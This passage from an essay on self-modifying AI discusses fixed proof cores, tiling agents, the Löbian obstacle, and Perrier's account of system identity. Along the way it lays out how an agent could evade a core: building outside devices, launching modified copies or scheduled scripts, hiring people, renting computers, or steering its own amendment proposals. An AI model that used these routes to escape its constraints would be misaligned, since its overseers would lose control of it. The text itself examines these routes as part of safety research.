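People can still amend a fixed core, because the definition forbids only changes made by the system. The designer could keep the specification in memory that the program can't write to, and replace it by hand when necessary. The case against a frozen specification therefore applies only to cores that nobody can amend.

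But an amendment interrupts the guarantee, because the induction for a fixed core starts from the assumption that every installed component meets its specification, and this may no longer be true. If T proves that anything meeting the old specification also meets the new one, every component can stay. Otherwise the program needs new proofs, and it may have to stop using some components until it finds replacements. In the Spanish example, the old sorting routine fails the new specification on any list containing both *chico* and *cuna*.

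People also have to judge the amendment without a proof that it is right, which can be difficult. Suppose the program reports that it is rejecting many good schedulers and proposes adding the axiom "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ. If "provable" refers to the old theory T, the amended theory is the next one in the reflection tower. If it refers to the amended theory itself, that theory is inconsistent. The two proposals could differ only in which list of axioms a line of code points to, and somebody who trusts T may find both equally reasonable.

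In this example the program also wrote the proposal. No replacement has altered the core, but if people approve whatever the program suggests, the program in effect controls its own specification. People who amend a core need an independent reason for each change, and preferably a way to test it on a copy of the system, for example by confirming that the amended core still rejects known bad components.

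Errors of judgement are rarer when only people outside the system amend the core, because there are fewer occasions for them. If people amend the core ten times and each amendment has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of at least one error is about 10%. If a thousand replacements each relied on human judgement, the error rate per replacement would have to be far lower to keep the overall risk the same.

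### Whether a program's own code is part of the world

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised a different objection in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by using one rule for acts on the outside world and another for changes to itself. In the archive example, the agent may act on the archive only if it has a T-proof that the act leads to the goal G. It may rewrite itself only if it has a T-proof that the new version will follow the same two rules. The parent then needs to prove only what the successor's code requires, and T may well prove that.

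One objection to a fixed core is that it draws an artificial boundary around the agent, whose code is stored in a physical machine that is part of the world. If the agent may not make a certain change to its own memory, it might build a device that makes the change from outside, or start a modified version of itself on another computer.

Löb's theorem makes it useless to replace the boundary with a single rule for everything. Under such a rule, an act is allowed if it leads to G, or if every act after it comes with a T-proof that it is allowed. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every act is allowed.

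1. Suppose T proves A. Then every future act has a T-proof that it is allowed.
2. By the second half of the rule, every act is therefore allowed, so A is true.
3. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □A → A.
4. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ A. The agent now has a proof that deleting the archive is allowed.

This argument fails with the boundary in place because an act on the archive still has to lead to G. The designer can't simply drop the boundary, because the special rule for successors depends on it to be safe.

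A reader of the paper proposed that the successor inherit the restriction. The parent would check that its successor acts only on T-proofs that its actions are safe, and that the successor never creates an agent without the same restrictions. The reader acknowledged that no agent in the series could then improve its basic logic, and asked whether that was too much to give up. The proposal is essentially a fixed core, and the loss seems moderate given the arguments about lost proofs.

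However, the proposal has to specify what counts as creating an agent. Suppose the program writes a script and leaves it on a server that runs every new file at midnight. If the rule doesn't cover the script, the program has built an unrestricted successor. If the rule treats the script as an ordinary act, the program needs a T-proof that running it leads to G, and the Löbian obstacle returns when the script acts on its own T-proofs. The designer could instead require proofs for all code that leaves the program, or prevent it from sending code out.

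A second part of the objection is that an agent that chooses acts by their consequences will keep a rule about successors only if it expects keeping the rule to lead to better results. If it sees a faster successor that the rule forbids, the rule is just an obstacle. In a 2024 post about his research on tiling, Demski similarly argued that if an AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it. He thinks designers should want constraints that the AI would choose to preserve, even if they don't plan to let it modify itself.

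This is a good reason not to build a core around a system whose goals favor removing it. The objection has less force against the four-part program, which doesn't choose acts by their consequences. It searches for components, and the core installs those that pass. If hardware protects the core's memory and the program has no other way to affect the world, the guarantee doesn't depend on the program having a reason to keep the core. But an agent that can send messages, hire people or rent computers has many ways around a core that controls only the agent's own memory.

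### Two debates about whether the obstacle matters

In an online discussion in 2013, a graduate student with experience in program verification challenged MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem. He pointed out that program analyzers cope well with undecidable questions because they can answer "unsure". A self-improving program that got this answer could propose a different change, and it could choose changes that are easy to verify. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and reason only about which groups can lead to which others. He also complained that the argument for studying the obstacle was very abstract, and that the concrete cases he knew were evidence against it.

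The student thought that a program which accepts only changes with a safety proof would be safe. Fallenstein replied that this conclusion relies on the reflection principle, which the program can't prove for its own logic, and that the obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability in general. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a series of AIs, each building the next, up to the millionth. Nobody can examine the millionth design in advance, so the first AI needs a general reason to expect that design to be safe, such as that every AI in the series accepts only safe successors.

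Both were right about different designs. With a fixed core, the designer makes Fallenstein's general argument outside T, and the first AI never has to consider the millionth. The obstacle matters if the first AI has to decide for itself whether starting the series will have good results. Fallenstein's example of a distant goal was that a descendant controlling whole solar systems of computers must not run simulations in which conscious beings suffer. Nobody has a formal specification for that, so the designer would be stuck before Löb's theorem became relevant.

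Fallenstein also argued that a self-improving AI might make billions of small changes, and that formal proof was the only known way to be confident enough in most of them. Fallenstein imagined a human mind running on a computer and editing itself with ordinary careful reasoning, and concluded that it would either eventually damage its values or stop working, or give up on most of the changes. Fallenstein admitted having only toy models in which the obstacle arises, because nobody could yet write down a realistic AI. The student thought that human reasoning, which doesn't run into the obstacle, might point to another method that was safe enough.

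Another participant described an AI that bakes cakes with a robot arm, in a box with a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any act with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The participant asked what would happen if the AI could also edit its own code, subject to the same veto. One reply was that the AI would be safe but couldn't improve much, because the module wasn't designed to evaluate code. The participant then asked whether the module would really forbid replacing one sorting algorithm with another. The module could allow the replacement if it had a specification for sorting routines, but it couldn't evaluate the change if it only predicted where the arm would go.

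Other critics said that an AI could test its successors in simulation instead of proving things about them. MIRI's side expected strongly self-modifying systems to be at least 15 years away. Twelve years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine was editing its own code, using benchmarks instead of proofs to evaluate the changes. So far, the critics have been right that practical systems wouldn't face the obstacle. But Fallenstein's concern about staying confident in a system over many changes still applies to systems that rely on tests, because small risks add up.

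By 2024, Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work on tiling who was still pursuing it. A commenter on his post said that solving the Löbian obstacle adds a lot of difficulty, and preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level", where the learning algorithm never changes but what it learns can be very general and powerful. The commenter thought desirable properties would be easier to establish for such a system, and was content to leave full self-improvement aside.

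Demski answered that he too had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought that probabilistic results could be strong enough and their solutions less suspicious-looking, and that it was better to prove properties of the whole system than to prove each act safe. But he doubted that a fixed meta level would stay in control. He asked how people who don't understand the algorithm a system has learned could rule out that it contains an agent with its own plans for self-improvement. Theorems about what learning eventually converges to would not settle this, because convergence takes too long in interesting systems. The commenter replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would also show that any such agent was contained.

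A fixed learning algorithm is a much weaker safeguard than a fixed proof core. The algorithm determines how a network changes during training, but it doesn't check the result against a specification. Even if the search component of the four-part program contained an agent of the kind Demski fears, every component it proposed would still need a proof that it meets the specification. The proof would guarantee only what the specification covers.

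### What makes it the same system

Perrier's *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) gives a reason that doesn't depend on proofs for keeping something fixed. If a system can edit the tests by which it recognizes and evaluates its own parts, it no longer has an unconditional standard for whether it is the same system after the edit. Ordinary software gets such a standard from outside, through version control, signed releases and institutional records.

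Perrier represents a system's states as vectors and uses three operators on them. U updates the system, D applies its tests, and R produces its description of itself. The order of updating and describing can matter. Suppose the four-part program labels its scheduler "fast" if the scheduler finishes a benchmark within one second, and the scheduler takes 0.8 seconds. An update lowers the limit to 0.5 seconds. The label is "fast" if the program describes itself first and carries the description through the update, but "slow" if it updates first, although the scheduler hasn't changed.

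The difference between the two orders is the *commutator* [U, R] = UR − RU. Perrier's main theorem covers self-descriptions built from the tests D together with operators that commute with U. In that case, [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. If R applies the tests twice, for example, then R = D² and

[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D].

So if an update changes the tests, the change usually carries over to the self-description, unless the terms happen to cancel.

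A system has what Perrier calls unconditional identity only if updating, testing and self-description all preserve some property of it. Perrier argues that a system that can change its own tests generally lacks such a property, so its identity depends on what an outside observer decides to hold fixed. Perrier acknowledges that the theorem doesn't rule such a property out, and the argument doesn't cover systems whose self-descriptions don't rely on such tests.

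Perrier cites the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine as designs that keep a standard fixed: the first its standard for proving benefit, the second its benchmarks. The description fits the Darwin Gödel Machine better, because a rewrite in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may replace all of the initial software, including the proof searcher. Its standard therefore lasts only until the machine proves that a different one would be better.

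The argument supports keeping something fixed but gives little guidance about what that should be. A serial number that stays the same through every update, test and self-description would satisfy Perrier's definition. The owners could then say that they still have the same machine, but not whether its current components still meet the original specification.
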